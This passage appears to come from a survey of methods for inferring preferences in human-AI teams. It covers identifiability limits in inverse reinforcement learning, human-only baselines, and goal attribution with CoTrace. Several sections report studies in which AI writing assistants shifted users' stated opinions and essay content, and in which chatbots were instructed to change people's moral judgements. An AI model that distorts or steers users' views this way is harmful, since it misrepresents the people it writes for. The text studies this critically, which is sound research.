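The experiments described earlier do rule out some explanations. Suppose Ana writes "Keep it cheap" when she is paying and "Keep it close" when a client is, and an experimenter sends both instructions to two models. The last two columns show which hotel she would like best under each of two explanations of the results.

| Instruction | Model 1 books | Model 2 books | Her favourite, plain reading | Her favourite, reversed reading |
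|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Keep it cheap" | P | P | P | R |
| "Keep it close" | Q | R | R | P |

Varying the instruction changed the bookings, so the planning map in both models depends on the instruction. This rules out a planner that books R whatever anyone types. It does not rule out a weaker version of the same account, in which Ana has no preference and types whatever comes to mind, and the planner follows her words.

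Swapping the model shows that the two maps differ, because Ana and her words stayed the same while "Keep it close" led to Q with one model and R with the other. Q and R are both best only at a weight of exactly 15 euros per minute. So if Ana cares only about price and walking, at least one model probably failed to book the best hotel for her, but the swap can't show which.

Neither experiment excludes the reversed reading, which fits every booking in the table. In the plain reading, her weight is 5 when she writes "Keep it cheap" and 20 when she writes "Keep it close". The reversed reading flips both rankings, so she secretly wants R when she asks for something cheap and P when she asks for something close. Model 2 would then book her least favourite hotel every time, and model 1 would do nearly as badly.

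The same trick works for any number of instructions and models. Write $b_k(i)$ for what model $k$ books when it receives instruction $i$. Choose any objectives $U_1, U_2, \dots$ to stand behind the instructions, as long as no two are the same, and define each model's planning map by

$$p_k(U_i) = b_k(i)$$

These maps reproduce all the results. Together, the two experiments rule out only explanations that assign the same objective to instructions that led to different bookings. If a map can also depend directly on the wording, the experiments don't rule out even those. Testing a twentieth model adds a twentieth map, which the experimenter can define in the same way.

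We can rule out the reversed reading only by assuming that people mean what they write, so that someone who writes "Keep it cheap" would rather pay less. Hardly anyone would object to this assumption, but it doesn't come from the bookings.

Asking Ana whether she likes her hotel would not solve the problem, because her answer is more behaviour, and $\pi$ already includes what she would say to any question. A reversed Ana praises the hotels she hates. Paying participants doesn't solve it either, because the bonus in the car negotiation gave them a common objective only if they wanted more money.

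Examining how a chooser reaches a decision may help identify its objective. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice calls with a strong poker hand that Bob can beat only with two particular cards, although Bob has been betting very confidently. If she judges the odds from the cards, she expects to win and wants the money, but if she judges them from Bob's confidence, she expects to lose and wants to flatter him by letting him win. Her call fits both objectives, even though they are exact opposites. Inspecting the program she follows could distinguish them, because it would show whether she calculates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. Even then, we would have to assume that a variable labelled "chance of winning" represents her chance of winning. Similarly, if an AI planner's written reasoning mentions "the user's budget", we would have to assume that the phrase represents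 the user's budget.

### What several environments can identify

Researchers who use inverse reinforcement learning normally avoid the theorem by fixing the planning map in advance. They might assume a rule like the logit, then work out how much about the reward is still unknown. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) showed that several rewards can often fit equally well even with unlimited data.

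The train trip from the previous section shows how different objectives can lead to the same choices. The team paid 60 euros for the early train instead of 40 for the late one, which let it book hotel Q. It may simply have wanted the shorter walk. Or it may have wanted the shorter walk but also valued buying an early ticket at 30 euros and disliked booking any hotel after an early arrival by the same amount. Those two amounts cancel on every possible trip, so both explanations predict the same bookings.

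*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) measures this ambiguity for a chooser who plans ahead with a known amount of randomness. The choices leave one number undetermined for each situation the chooser can be in. But if the observer sees the chooser pursue the same reward in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount rates (how much less the chooser values later rewards), only a constant remains unknown. That constant does not matter, because adding the same amount to every reward changes no choices.

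For the train trip, the second environment could be a day when engineering works make both trains arrive after Q's reception closes. A team that only wants a short walk and a low price now buys the late ticket, because both tickets lead to P. A team that enjoys early tickets still buys the early one, because 60 − 30 is less than 40.

In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turned Cao and colleagues' condition into a test experimenters can run on the environments beforehand. They also found a case that no number of environments can resolve, where something like the weather changes regardless of what the chooser does. People's choices can't reveal how much they like sunshine if those choices don't affect it. For Ana this is mostly harmless, since a liking for sunshine that adds the same amount to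 every hotel doesn't affect which one she prefers. Limiting the reward to a few features, such as price and minutes, also makes it easier to identify.

How much we can infer from choices depends on what we assume about the chooser. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers an agent that is still learning what to do. If we assume only that its regret becomes negligible over time, we can infer its favourite action in each situation but nothing general about how it ranks the others. In Ana's case, we would learn that she likes Q best, but not whether she prefers P to R. If we assume instead that the agent's choices follow a logit-like rule, the paper's guarantees cover the whole reward.

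But a stronger assumption does more damage if it is wrong. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that under two common noisy-choice rules, the remaining ambiguity is harmless as long as the rule is right and the environment stays the same. If the environment's dynamics or the discount rate changes even slightly, or the observer had either slightly wrong to begin with, the inferred reward is no longer guaranteed to lead to good choices. On a scale where 0 means that two rewards rank all behaviour identically and 1 is the greatest possible difference, the distance between the inferred and true rewards cannot be guaranteed to be below 0.5. These are worst cases and don't show how large the error usually is. Skalse and Abate also cite experiments in which a wrong model of human choice caused large errors, but a less wrong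 one caused smaller errors.

All of this work rules out the sign-reversed explanation by assuming from the start that choosers favour what they value, not by observation. Observing more environments can't replace that assumption, because the reversed map produces the same behaviour in all of them. A model swap also doesn't count as a second environment in Cao and colleagues' sense, because it leaves the environment unchanged and replaces part of the planning map with something unknown. Their result requires the environment to change while the map stays known.

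### The assumptions a study of teams should declare

People often work out each other's goals correctly. When a colleague swears at a jammed printer, for example, people can tell she didn't want it to jam. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and infer that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Their theorem applies to human observers too, so these assumptions can't have come from observation alone.

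This answer seems good enough for everyday life, and it lets us treat the reversed Ana as far-fetched. It is less reassuring about AI planners, because people have much less experience of how they go wrong. For example, few travellers would guess that their planner chose a hotel because it came first on the list.

Since some assumptions are unavoidable, a study should state them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) does this well. It infers rewards from 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 driving on a simulated highway. It lists three assumptions about planning, with evidence for each: a person has one reward however far ahead they look, they look only a limited distance ahead, and that distance depends on the situation. The resulting model correctly predicted 64.7% of actions on the road and 71.8%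 on the highway, compared with 54.9% and 62.9% under the standard assumption of unlimited foresight. Prediction can therefore help to choose between two stated planning maps, but it can't confirm the reward, because a sign-reversed version of the model would predict exactly as well.

For a team like Ana's, the list should cover at least five things:

- **What the instruction reveals.** "Near the venue" might mean only that she prefers a shorter walk, other things being equal. If the study draws a number from it, it should explain how.
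- **What the objective can include.** A study that allows only price and walking will interpret a taste for good breakfasts as something else.
- **How each member chooses.** Ana and the AI planner need separate rules, including the kinds of mistakes each one makes.
- **What each member knew.** An experimenter who assumes that Ana saw all four hotels, when the planner showed her only two, can misjudge her weight.
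- **What stays the same.** Comparing models or prices requires Ana's objective to stay fixed, which is false if a planner changes what she wants.

The experimenter should then replace the doubtful assumptions one at a time and report which conclusions change. If the estimate of the team's weight stays near 10 euros per minute under several plausible choice rules, the rule matters little. If it varies from 5 to 20, the estimate depends mostly on which rule the experimenter assumes.

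Even under all five assumptions, the experimenter can't tell from the word "near" and a booking at R whether Ana would pay 20 euros or 5 for each minute less of walking. In either case she would prefer a shorter walk and could sincerely say "near". The experimenter needs evidence of her weight that doesn't pass through the planner, such as which hotel she chooses when she books for herself.

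## Comparing teams with people who work without AI

A human-only baseline is what people choose or produce on the same task without AI. For Ana, it would be a hotel booked without an AI planner's help. Researchers can collect such a baseline in several ways, depending on the question they want to answer.

### Three kinds of baseline

The simplest baseline is Ana booking alone. The difference between her booking and the team's is the full effect of adding the planner, which includes its wider search, its skill and mistakes, and any trade-offs it fills in. Experimenters can't easily observe Ana in both conditions, because she knows the hotels after one booking. They can instead randomly assign people to work with or without AI, which shows the average difference between the two groups but not what any one person would have done.

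Ana could also get help from another person, such as a travel agent who receives the same instruction. The agent also has to decide how much a shorter walk is worth, so part of the gap between Ana alone and Ana with a planner would arise whoever she asked. Comparing the planner with the travel agent isolates the part that is specific to AI. The car negotiations lacked this comparison. Travel agents have their own tastes, so the experimenter would need many of them.

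Finally, Ana can write down which hotel she would book before she sees the planner's proposal. This compares her with herself a few minutes earlier, so it isolates what the proposal changed. But writing down her choice first may make her harder to influence. In *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026), 19 people watched replays of themselves writing with an AI that suggested text at the cursor. They had often started judging its suggestions before working out their own ideas, and then built on what it suggested. In logs of 1,291 sessions, seeing suggestions about a topic strongly predicted that the topic would appear in the essay, even after accounting for text the writer had accepted directly. Planning first gives Ana ideas she might never have formed in ordinary use, so this baseline probably understates the planner's everyday influence. The study's assistant was an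 old GPT-3 model instructed to take sides, though, so the effect may be weaker with other assistants.

### The menu problem

Suppose Ana searches alone, finds only P and S, and picks S. S costs 120 euros more than P and saves 10 minutes, so her weight is above 12 euros per minute. The planner then finds all four hotels, and the team books R, which is best for anyone whose weight is above 15. The team spends 100 euros more than Ana did alone, but a weight of 20 is consistent with both bookings. The planner may just have found a hotel that Ana would have chosen herself if she had known about it.

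If she picks P when working alone, her weight is below 12. No weight below 12 makes R the best of the four, so unless somebody made a mistake, the team's choice of R implies a different trade-off from hers.

A changed objective can also leave the booking unchanged. Suppose Ana's weight is 20, but she finds only P and Q, and books Q. A planner with a weight of 10 looks at all four hotels and also books Q. The bookings match, even though the planner gave her minutes half the weight she does and rejected the hotel she would have liked best.

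An experimenter can separate the effect of the list from the effect of the choice by varying both. In the next table, Ana's weight is 13 and the planner's is 20.

| | Ana chooses | The planner chooses |
|---|---|---|
| From Ana's list (P and S) | S, 420 euros | S, 420 euros |
| From the planner's list (all four) | Q, 400 euros | R, 520 euros |

The price is 100 euros higher when the planner does everything than when Ana works alone. If Ana had chosen from the longer list, the price would have fallen by 20 euros, and the planner's different weight on walking then adds 120. Ana and the planner would choose the same option from Ana's list, so comparing their choices on that list alone would not have shown that they value walking differently.

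The planner leaves Ana better off than she was alone, even though it uses a different weight. At 13 euros per minute, R has a total of 572, compared with 615 for S. She would do better still, at 556, if the planner searched and she chose. So a team can beat the human-only baseline by the person's own standard while pursuing a different objective.

### Essays written with and without AI

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly chose 45 to write without AI and let the other 55 use GPT-4o mini however they liked. Twenty-eight of those 55 had the model generate less than 40% of their text, if any, and used it mainly for information or advice. The other 27 relied on it heavily.

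The share of essays that took a neutral position, as judged by an AI, was 68.9% higher among the heavy users than in the control group (p = 0.017). Heavy users' essays also contained about half as many pronouns. Heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than the control group did, but were about as satisfied with them. The people who used the model mainly for information or advice wrote essays similar in content to the control group's and rated them similarly.

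The experiment randomized access to the model but not how heavily people relied on it, and people with no firm view about money may have been more willing to let it write the essay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of people are undecided and would write a neutral essay with or without the model, and that 85% of them rely heavily on it when they can, compared with 35% of everyone else. Then 51% of heavy users would write neutral essays, 70% more than the 30% in the control group, even though the model changed nobody's conclusion.

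That would take a very strong tendency and would leave only 9% of the light users neutral, well below the share in the control group. The fair test compares all 55 people who had access with the 45 who didn't, because random assignment makes those two groups alike on average.

It is also unclear whether the neutral essays misrepresented their writers' views. The questionnaire before the task covered people's attitudes to AI, their own creativity and their writing preferences, but a record of what each person thought about money and happiness would have helped more.

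For their other comparison, Abdulhai and colleagues used 86 essays that students wrote about self-driving cars in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. A human expert had commented on each first draft, and the student had then revised it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. The students' revisions are close to the baseline of a person helped by another person. The comparison also largely avoids the menu problem, because the students and the models started from the same material.

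The models changed the essays far more than the students did. One measure compares how often each word appears before and after revision, with zero meaning no change in frequencies. The students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. When the models were asked to improve the essays generally, Claude Haiku, which distorted them least, averaged 0.476, and many of GPT-5 mini's revisions scored above 0.7. The models cut pronouns by 40% to 60% and added 57% to 90% more adjectives, while the students changed the share of any part of speech by less than about 5%. Asking for minimal edits reduced the changes only a little, with pronouns still falling by 31% to 56%.

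A big revision can still be faithful to what the writer meant. The students may have stopped early because they were tired, and may have made fewer changes than the expert wanted. The direction of the changes is better evidence. All three models moved the essays towards supporting self-driving cars, while the students' own revisions moved them in many different directions. One student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku, told to correct the grammar, changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". No student had a chance to see these revisions and object, so the revisions show what the models do by default rather than what a team would have submitted.

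The same paper also compares human and AI reviews of the same submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference. Each submission had one review written by a person and one that a detector classified as AI-generated. The AI reviews were 136% more likely to comment on reproducibility and 84% more likely to comment on scalability, while the human reviews commented more on clarity and relevance. This looks like a difference in how the reviews trade off these qualities. The average scores were 4.43 for AI reviews and 4.13 for human ones, a much smaller gap than the full point claimed in the abstract. But the conference had forbidden AI-generated reviews, and reviewers who break that rule may judge papers differently even when they write their own reviews.

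### Recording the writer's own version first

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, recorded people's views before any AI was involved. In their main study, 1,501 British adults each responded to three political propositions. They rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a new paragraph based on either the rating, the reasons or the person's paragraph, and the person could edit the new paragraph until it reflected their opinion.

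People edited the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time, and most of the edits were minor. They preferred it to their own in 63% of cases, and in about half of those they said it reflected their opinion better. A separate group of 10,017 readers, who didn't know AI was involved, judged the writers of the AI versions to be more politically extreme (by 4.5 points out of 100) and more confident (by 7.8).

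The shift was larger when the model had less information about the writer. Across 20 such scales, the average difference between the human and AI versions was 10.5 points when the model had only the agreement rating and 10.2 when it had the list of reasons. When it had the full paragraph, the difference was 6.0 points if it was told to improve the paragraph and 4.8 if it was told to rewrite it. A model that receives only a number has to invent the reasons, which probably accounts for much of the larger difference. A full paragraph leaves much less to invent, but nearly half of the shift remained.

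Readers' impressions can't show which version was closer to what the writer thought. Someone who rates their agreement at 90 may write a mild paragraph because they are not used to arguing in print, so the more extreme AI version could be the more accurate one. It could help to check whether the AI version moved readers' estimates of the writer's position towards or away from the rating the writer gave at the start. Most writers said they wouldn't want AI to make them look more extreme. But when Röttger and colleagues warned a new group that this tends to happen, its members edited and accepted the AI's text about as often as before.

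### One model in three roles

A team's distance from the baseline also depends on how the person and the model divide the work. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, kept the model fixed, as Gemini 2.5 Flash, and varied its role. Their 243 participants traded coloured chips in groups of three. The researchers gave each player private values for the colours and paid a bonus for increasing the value of their chips. Each group played three games in random order, with a different kind of help in each:

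- An Advisor proposed a move, which the player could accept or change.
- A Coach commented on a move that the player had already drafted.
- A Delegate made the move itself, and the player could not veto it.

Players could also ignore the help on any turn.

The baseline was 72 groups from an earlier study who played without AI and achieved 0.537 of the greatest possible gain. This share was 0.006 higher with the Advisor available, 0.026 higher with the Coach and 0.084 higher with the Delegate. The abstract describes the Delegate's improvement as significant, but its p-value rises from 0.033 to 0.10 when corrected for the three comparisons. The players with and without AI also came from different studies, so they were not randomly assigned to the two conditions, although the recruitment, pay and interface matched.

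Another reason to be careful with the 0.084 is that it puts the Delegate groups at about 0.62, above the 0.595 that all-AI groups achieved in simulation, even though players delegated only about half of their proposals. Perhaps people and AI trade better together, but a margin of error of about 0.08 either way could easily explain the difference.

Zhu and colleagues explain the Delegate's advantage by what they call a human filter. Players could water down the AI's proposals when they had an Advisor or a Coach, but not when they had a Delegate. Their figures fit this explanation only partly. AI-assisted proposals led to 158 trades in the Advisor games and 160 in the Delegate games, with nearly the same average gain (3.20 and 3.29). Proposals that players made without AI led to 157 trades with an average gain of 2.68 in the Advisor games, and 186 trades with an average gain of 3.11 in the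 Delegate games. When trades are multiplied by average gain, proposals made without AI account for nearly nine-tenths of the Delegate games' lead. The researchers suggest that the Delegate's offers improved everyone's trading, but they warn that stronger players may have chosen to play for themselves.

The contrast between Advisor and Coach is more useful than the scores for judging influence. When players asked the Advisor for an offer, 70.6% submitted it unchanged. When players drafted an offer and then heard from the Coach, only 30.5% changed theirs. The same model seems to have had much more influence over the final offer when it went first, which fits what Bhat and colleagues found about writers. The two percentages aren't exactly comparable, because some players would have made the Advisor's offer anyway and the Coach sometimes had little to correct. Players also had only 60 seconds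 per turn and spent about 10 of them waiting for the model, which discouraged them from reconsidering. The planner effect measured by swapping models may therefore differ between these roles.

The researchers assigned the chips' values, so a higher score mostly measures competence. But people playing without AI tended towards even swaps, such as one chip for one chip, and those who changed the Advisor's offers made them smaller more often than larger. As with the even splits in the car negotiations, the reason could be caution or fairness. If it was fairness, a Delegate that traded for chip value alone was pursuing a different objective from theirs. When players were asked which kind of help they would want next time, 44% chose the Advisor and 19% the Delegate, and many who chose the Advisor mentioned keeping control.

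### Changed product or changed person

An essay can change while its author's opinion stays the same. Likewise, the team may book R while Ana still values a minute at 5 euros, or she may have come to value it at 20. To tell these apart, the experimenter can combine before-and-after measurements, taken without the planner present, with a control group:

$$\text{effect} = (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{AI}} - (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{control}}$$

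Suppose people who discuss their trip with a planner go from 8 euros per minute to 14, while people who only read notes about the trip go from 8 to 10. Thinking about the trip seems to add 2 euros per minute, and the conversation another 4.

Rahman and colleagues used this calculation in their study of people who discussed a dilemma with a model before writing advice. Achievement and power values accounted for most of the shift towards personal values. People also kept words and ideas from the conversation in their written advice, so both the advice and the people writing it changed. How much people liked or trusted the model did not predict whose values moved, which suggests that an experimenter can't identify the people affected by asking what they thought of the model.

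The control group read AI-generated text, so the study isolates the effect of having a conversation. If reading the text also shifted people's values, subtracting the control group's change removed that part of the effect, and the full effect of AI could be larger or smaller than the reported one. Participants also wrote their advice before they filled in the questionnaire, and people partly infer their own attitudes from what they have just written. Some of the measured change in their values may therefore have come from the change in their advice. Giving half of the participants the questionnaire before they write would test this.

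That shift was short-lived, but other effects last longer. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which five-minute chats with a chatbot instructed to change people's moral judgements did so for two weeks. Neutral chats had no effect.

The experimenter's findings depend on how long a change lasts. Suppose Ana's weight rises from 5 to 20 while she talks to the planner, then falls back to 5 by the time she pays the bill. R is the best hotel for her if the experimenter uses her weight from straight after the conversation, but it is 115 euros worse than P if the experimenter uses her weight at checkout.

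## Tracing who introduced each goal during a collaboration

Comparing bookings made with and without a planner can show that the planner changed something, but not where in the conversation it happened. An experimenter with a transcript can record who proposed, changed and accepted each goal.

Suppose Ana asks for one night in a hotel near the venue. The planner shows her hotel P and mentions the 25-minute walk. She replies that the walk must take at most 15 minutes. The planner says it will also require free cancellation, which all four hotels offer, and books hotel Q.

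| What they settled | Kind | Proposed by | Changed by | Accepted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hotel for one night | Goal | Ana | Nobody | The planner |
| Near the venue | Requirement | Ana | Ana, to "15 minutes at most" | The planner |
| Free cancellation | Requirement | The planner | Nobody | Ana, by not objecting |
| Q rather than R | Decision | The planner | Nobody | Ana, by paying |

Q and R both meet the requirements, and only someone who values a minute at less than 15 euros prefers Q. So the planner settled the trade-off in the last row, after it and the human had finished discussing requirements.

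### Turning a conversation into scores

In *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of record with CoTrace, which runs a transcript through a series of AI models. They define a goal as an outcome, such as a one-day itinerary for Manhattan, plus a set of requirements. A requirement is the smallest condition that someone could check with a yes or no, such as a rest stop after lunch. Broad goals contain narrower ones, such as a plan for the afternoon. CoTrace doesn't try to infer unspoken intentions, so it counts only goals that someone states in the conversation.

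First, a model splits each message into single actions, such as requesting, suggesting or drafting. It labels each action as shaping (proposing a goal, requirement or direction), executing (carrying one out) or neither. Next, a model lists the requirements and notes which actions created, revised or deleted each one. It then looks back at earlier messages with a similar meaning and judges whether each action in them influenced the requirement. An action that creates the requirement gets 5 points, other direct influence gets 4 or 5, and indirect influence, such as showing something that prompts the other party to add a requirement, gets 1 to 3. The score of party $p$ in role $\rho$ for requirement $r$ is

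$$M(p, \rho, r) = \sum_{a \in A_p} \mathbf{1}[\mathrm{role}(a) = \rho] \, I(a \to r)$$

Here $A_p$ is the set of that party's actions, and $I(a \to r)$ is the number of points action $a$ gets for the requirement. The bracket equals 1 if the action has role $\rho$ and 0 otherwise.

In Ana's conversation, she gets 5 shaping points for the 15-minute limit, and the planner gets 5 for free cancellation. The planner also prompted her limit by showing her hotel P, which might earn the planner 3 points for indirect influence. But this formula treats showing a hotel as an executing action, so those points go to execution and the planner's share of the shaping stays at 50%. If they counted as shaping, its share would be 8 out of 13 points, or 62%.

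The coding rules also leave out what matters most for a trade-off weight. They exclude from the requirements one-off decisions, such as booking Q rather than R, and anything phrased as a wish, with words like "ideally" or "maybe". A trade-off such as "I'd pay a bit more to walk less" is also hard to turn into a yes-or-no condition. CoTrace can therefore show who set the limits on the planner's choice, but it largely misses who decided the trade-offs within those limits.

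### How reliable is the coding?

One of the researchers checked a sample of CoTrace's output by hand and accepted 96.6% of the goals, 92.2% of the requirements and 95.1% of the influence labels. These figures cover only what CoTrace extracted, so they don't show how many goals it missed.

Six of the nine wrong influence labels credited the wrong party. In some of these cases, the user had stated a broad goal and the AI had worked out the specific requirements, but the judging model gave the user the main credit. Kim and colleagues also tested the effect of random errors by adding them to the labels. Even with errors in 30% of the labels, the AI's share of the shaping changed by only 0.7 percentage points. Random errors partly cancel out, however, so this test doesn't rule out a larger effect from a consistent tendency to credit the user.

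The choice of judging model can matter much more. GPT-5.2, the main judge, traced 37% of requirements to the AI, while Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, traced 77%. Claude 4.5 Sonnet agreed with GPT-5.2 much more closely. When both started from the same list of requirements, their scores for users' shaping had a rank correlation of 0.84.

### Who set the requirements

Kim and colleagues applied CoTrace to 638 real conversations with commercial chatbots about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. Depending on the type of task, people did 75% to 89% of the shaping and the AI did 96% to 99% of the executing.

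The AI's share of the shaping was 11% to 26%, with a large difference between broad and specific goals. The AI rarely set the overall goal, but it created 33% of the individual requirements in academic writing, 38% in planning and 47% in data analysis. The specific requirements matter more for questions like Ana's, because nobody doubts that the hotel was her idea.

In programming and data analysis, the AI often added kinds of requirements that users rarely raised, such as technical constraints and correctness checks. In writing and planning, its requirements were mostly similar to the users' own.

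AI agents that can act without replying first seemed to shape goals much less than chatbots. In a separate set of logs, agents created 5% of the requirements in writing, 6% in data analysis and 18% in planning. Kim and colleagues conclude that agents take less initiative in shaping goals, but agents may make just as many choices and mention fewer of them.

A simulation by the same researchers is consistent with this second explanation. They had AI models play both the user and the assistant, and compared assistants that could act silently with assistants that had to send a message before using any tool. Requiring a message raised the assistant's share of the requirements from 24.5% to 42.9%. The rule may have led assistants to propose more, or only to announce choices they would have made anyway. Users may have no time to object even to an announced requirement, because the simulated assistants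 fully carried out 35.3% of their own requirements in the same turn they introduced them. A planner that silently books P adds no requirement, so its shaping score is zero.

### Planning with a person and with a chatbot

Kim and colleagues also had ten students, in five pairs, each plan a one-day trip with a chatbot and another with their partner over Slack. The student's share of the shaping ranged from 36.2% to 92.0% with the chatbot, while one person's share ranged from 7.4% to 100% when two students planned together. Indirect influence made up 25.3% of influential utterances with the chatbot and 14.8% between people.

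Five human pairs are too few for a firm comparison, and the tasks differed. Students planned a day for their visiting parents with the chatbot, but with a partner they planned a trip that both would take, so both had their own tastes to consider. One student avoided asking for restaurants that served meat because their partner was vegetarian. The partner influenced the plan without proposing anything, and a transcript can't show that influence.

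The parents' trip also shows that the first person to state a goal isn't always its source. The researchers' instructions said that the parents wanted a relaxed pace, little walking and famous landmarks. A student who passed these requirements on to the chatbot would look like their source in the transcript, although the researchers had written them.

The students then rated from 1 to 5 how much they and the chatbot had contributed, both before and after seeing CoTrace's analysis of their conversation.

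| Contribution rated | Average change | Average size of change, ignoring direction |
|---|---|---|
| Own shaping of the goal | +0.2 | 1.0 |
| Chatbot's shaping of the goal | −0.4 | 1.6 |
| Own execution | −1.8 | 1.8 |
| Chatbot's execution | +0.5 | 0.5 |

The abstract's "nearly 2 points" is the drop in students' ratings of their own execution. Students' ratings of how much the chatbot shaped the goal fell slightly on average, although individual ratings changed a lot in both directions.

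The word "execution" is misleading here, though, because the questionnaire's example of it was "determining where to go or not to go", which for Ana would include choosing between Q and R. Some of the 1.8-point drop may therefore reflect students realising that the chatbot had made choices about what they wanted. Nine of the ten said the analysis showed them something new. The student whose words gave the paper its title said, "although I agree with the final outputs, I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions".

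This is weak evidence that people misjudge their own role, because the study had ten participants and no control group that rated itself twice without seeing the analysis. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the students may also have adjusted their ratings to match the percentages on the screen.

In a smaller test, two graduate students acted as teaching assistants and used CoTrace to review how two other students had used AI for an assignment. The assistants revised three of their four ratings of how much each student relied on AI. They didn't change any grades, including the 0 that one assistant had given a student and the 100 that the other had given the same student.

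### Whose ideas last in a story

Influence can also be measured without first deciding what counts as a goal. In *Directional Alignment and Narrative Agency in Human-LLM Co-Writing*, Fundal and Bizzoni (2026) studied 87 stories in which a person and an AI took turns adding about 25 to 30 words. A separate language model estimated how surprising each turn was, given the story so far, and how much that turn helped predict the partner's next one. The people's turns were more surprising and had more influence on what came next. But the study included no stories written by two people, so it couldn't show whether human ideas last longer or whether AI models follow whatever their partner writes.

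*Humans Introduce, Models Elaborate* (Fundal, Bizzoni and colleagues, 2026) added that comparison by analysing 97 stories written by a person and an AI, 36 by two people and 80 by two copies of the same AI model. The next table shows how much more predictable a turn made the following one, beyond what the earlier story had already made predictable.

| Who wrote the turn | A person replied | An AI replied |
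|---|---|---|
| A person | 17.2% | 30.0% |
| An AI | 12.0% | 38.4% |

The reduction depends much more on who replies than on who wrote the turn. Averaged over both kinds of writer, it is 34.2% when an AI replies and 14.6% when a person does. Averaged over both kinds of partner, it is 23.6% for turns by people and 25.2% for turns by AI. So people's ideas seem to last in mixed pairs mainly because AI models build on what they are given. In one story, a participant made a whale climb onto land, and the AI then described its flippers on the rocky shore.

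People introduced more new material than the AI. The earlier story accounted for 30.2% of the information in their turns, compared with 52.8% for the AI's turns in the same stories. But the measure of influence covers only the next turn, so it doesn't show whether an idea remains at the end of the story. The figure for AI pairs may also be high because both partners are copies of the same model, which makes each one's turns easy for the other to follow.

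These results fit CoTrace's account, in which people set the direction and AI fills in the details. But even an unsurprising detail can determine which hotel Ana ends up with. If she asks for somewhere cheap and the planner adds "under 350 euros", the addition would score low on novelty but rule out every hotel except P. Fundal and colleagues also note that their measures can't show what an author intended.

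### Preferences that appear during planning

For *How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight travellers and nine travel agents about how they plan trips. The travellers also tried two AI planning tools in the summer of 2024, so their complaints about those tools are dated. Their accounts of how preferences develop probably still apply.

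One traveller knew what kind of hotel she liked but couldn't describe it, so she preferred to browse until she recognised it. A planner that described such a hotel to her would have been the first to state a preference she already had. Travel agents draw out such preferences on purpose. One asks new clients about memorable trips, and when some described a special meal in Paris, she concluded that food mattered to them, which made her the first to state a preference she had learned from them.

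The same traveller was planning a trip to Japan when she saw a picture of red maple leaves and started looking for places that would still have autumn colours on her travel dates. If she later discussed the trip with a planner, the transcript would show her introducing this goal, although the picture had given her the idea.

Preferences also become more specific during a collaboration. A mother looking for child-friendly restaurants rejected one after reading a review that called it the noisiest the reviewer had ever visited. An experimenter could record "quiet" as a new requirement or as a clearer version of "child-friendly". If a planner had pointed out the noise, the experimenter would credit it with adding a requirement in the first case, but only with refining hers in the second.

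### Is the first to say it the source?

Suppose the planner proposes free cancellation just as Ana is about to ask for it. The transcript would be the same if the idea had never occurred to her. Asking her afterwards may not help, because people often misremember who contributed what. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) reports an experiment in which people developed ideas with or without AI. When AI had supplied only the idea, the odds that people correctly remembered who had elaborated it were 65% lower than when they had done everything themselves.

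The experimenter could ask Ana to list her requirements beforehand, as a human-only baseline, but she may leave out preferences she would recognise only on seeing an example. A better test is to withhold the suggestion from a random half of users. If 60% of that half ask for free cancellation anyway, and everyone who gets the suggestion accepts it, the suggestion caused about 40% of users to adopt that goal, though not necessarily Ana.

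Crediting the first speaker can also hide the human's part in choosing. One student in Kim and colleagues' study started from the chatbot's suggestions and picked the ones she wanted, but CoTrace gave her almost no credit for execution. She said, "I guess it doesn't see the cognitive work of choosing between the items."

A different problem arises when the planner states something that Ana's instruction already implied. If she asks for a hotel near a venue in Lyon, the planner adds nothing by writing "the hotel must be in Lyon", but by writing "at most 15 minutes on foot" it chooses one of several reasonable meanings of "near". Such cases are common. Kim and colleagues examined 30 requirements that the AI had created and traced 14 to a broad goal or preference that the user had expressed.

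The AI's share therefore depends partly on how much the user leaves unsaid. In another simulation, Kim and colleagues told the simulated users to be vague, and the assistant's share of the requirements rose from 30.7% to 69.6%. (The size of this effect is uncertain because the overall increase, about 39 points, is larger than the increases they report for the two versions of the simulation, 31.8 and 17.8 points.) The assistants were the same models in both conditions, so the higher share doesn't mean that their tendency to impose goals had increased.

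A model swap could help separate what an instruction implies from what a planner adds. If ten planners receive Ana's request and all ten search only in Lyon, the instruction probably implied that restriction, though the planners may instead share a bias. If their walking limits range from 10 to 30 minutes, each planner supplied its own number.

Finally, suppose the planner lists free cancellation among six conditions, and Ana clicks "approve" without reading them. The planner was both the first to state the condition and its source, so the assumption holds here. But Ana's click isn't evidence that she considered the condition. *Kolab* (2026), a benchmark of people working with AI agents, classifies responses to an AI's output as adopting, modifying or rejecting it. Using an output unchanged counts as adopting it, whether or not the person checked it first.

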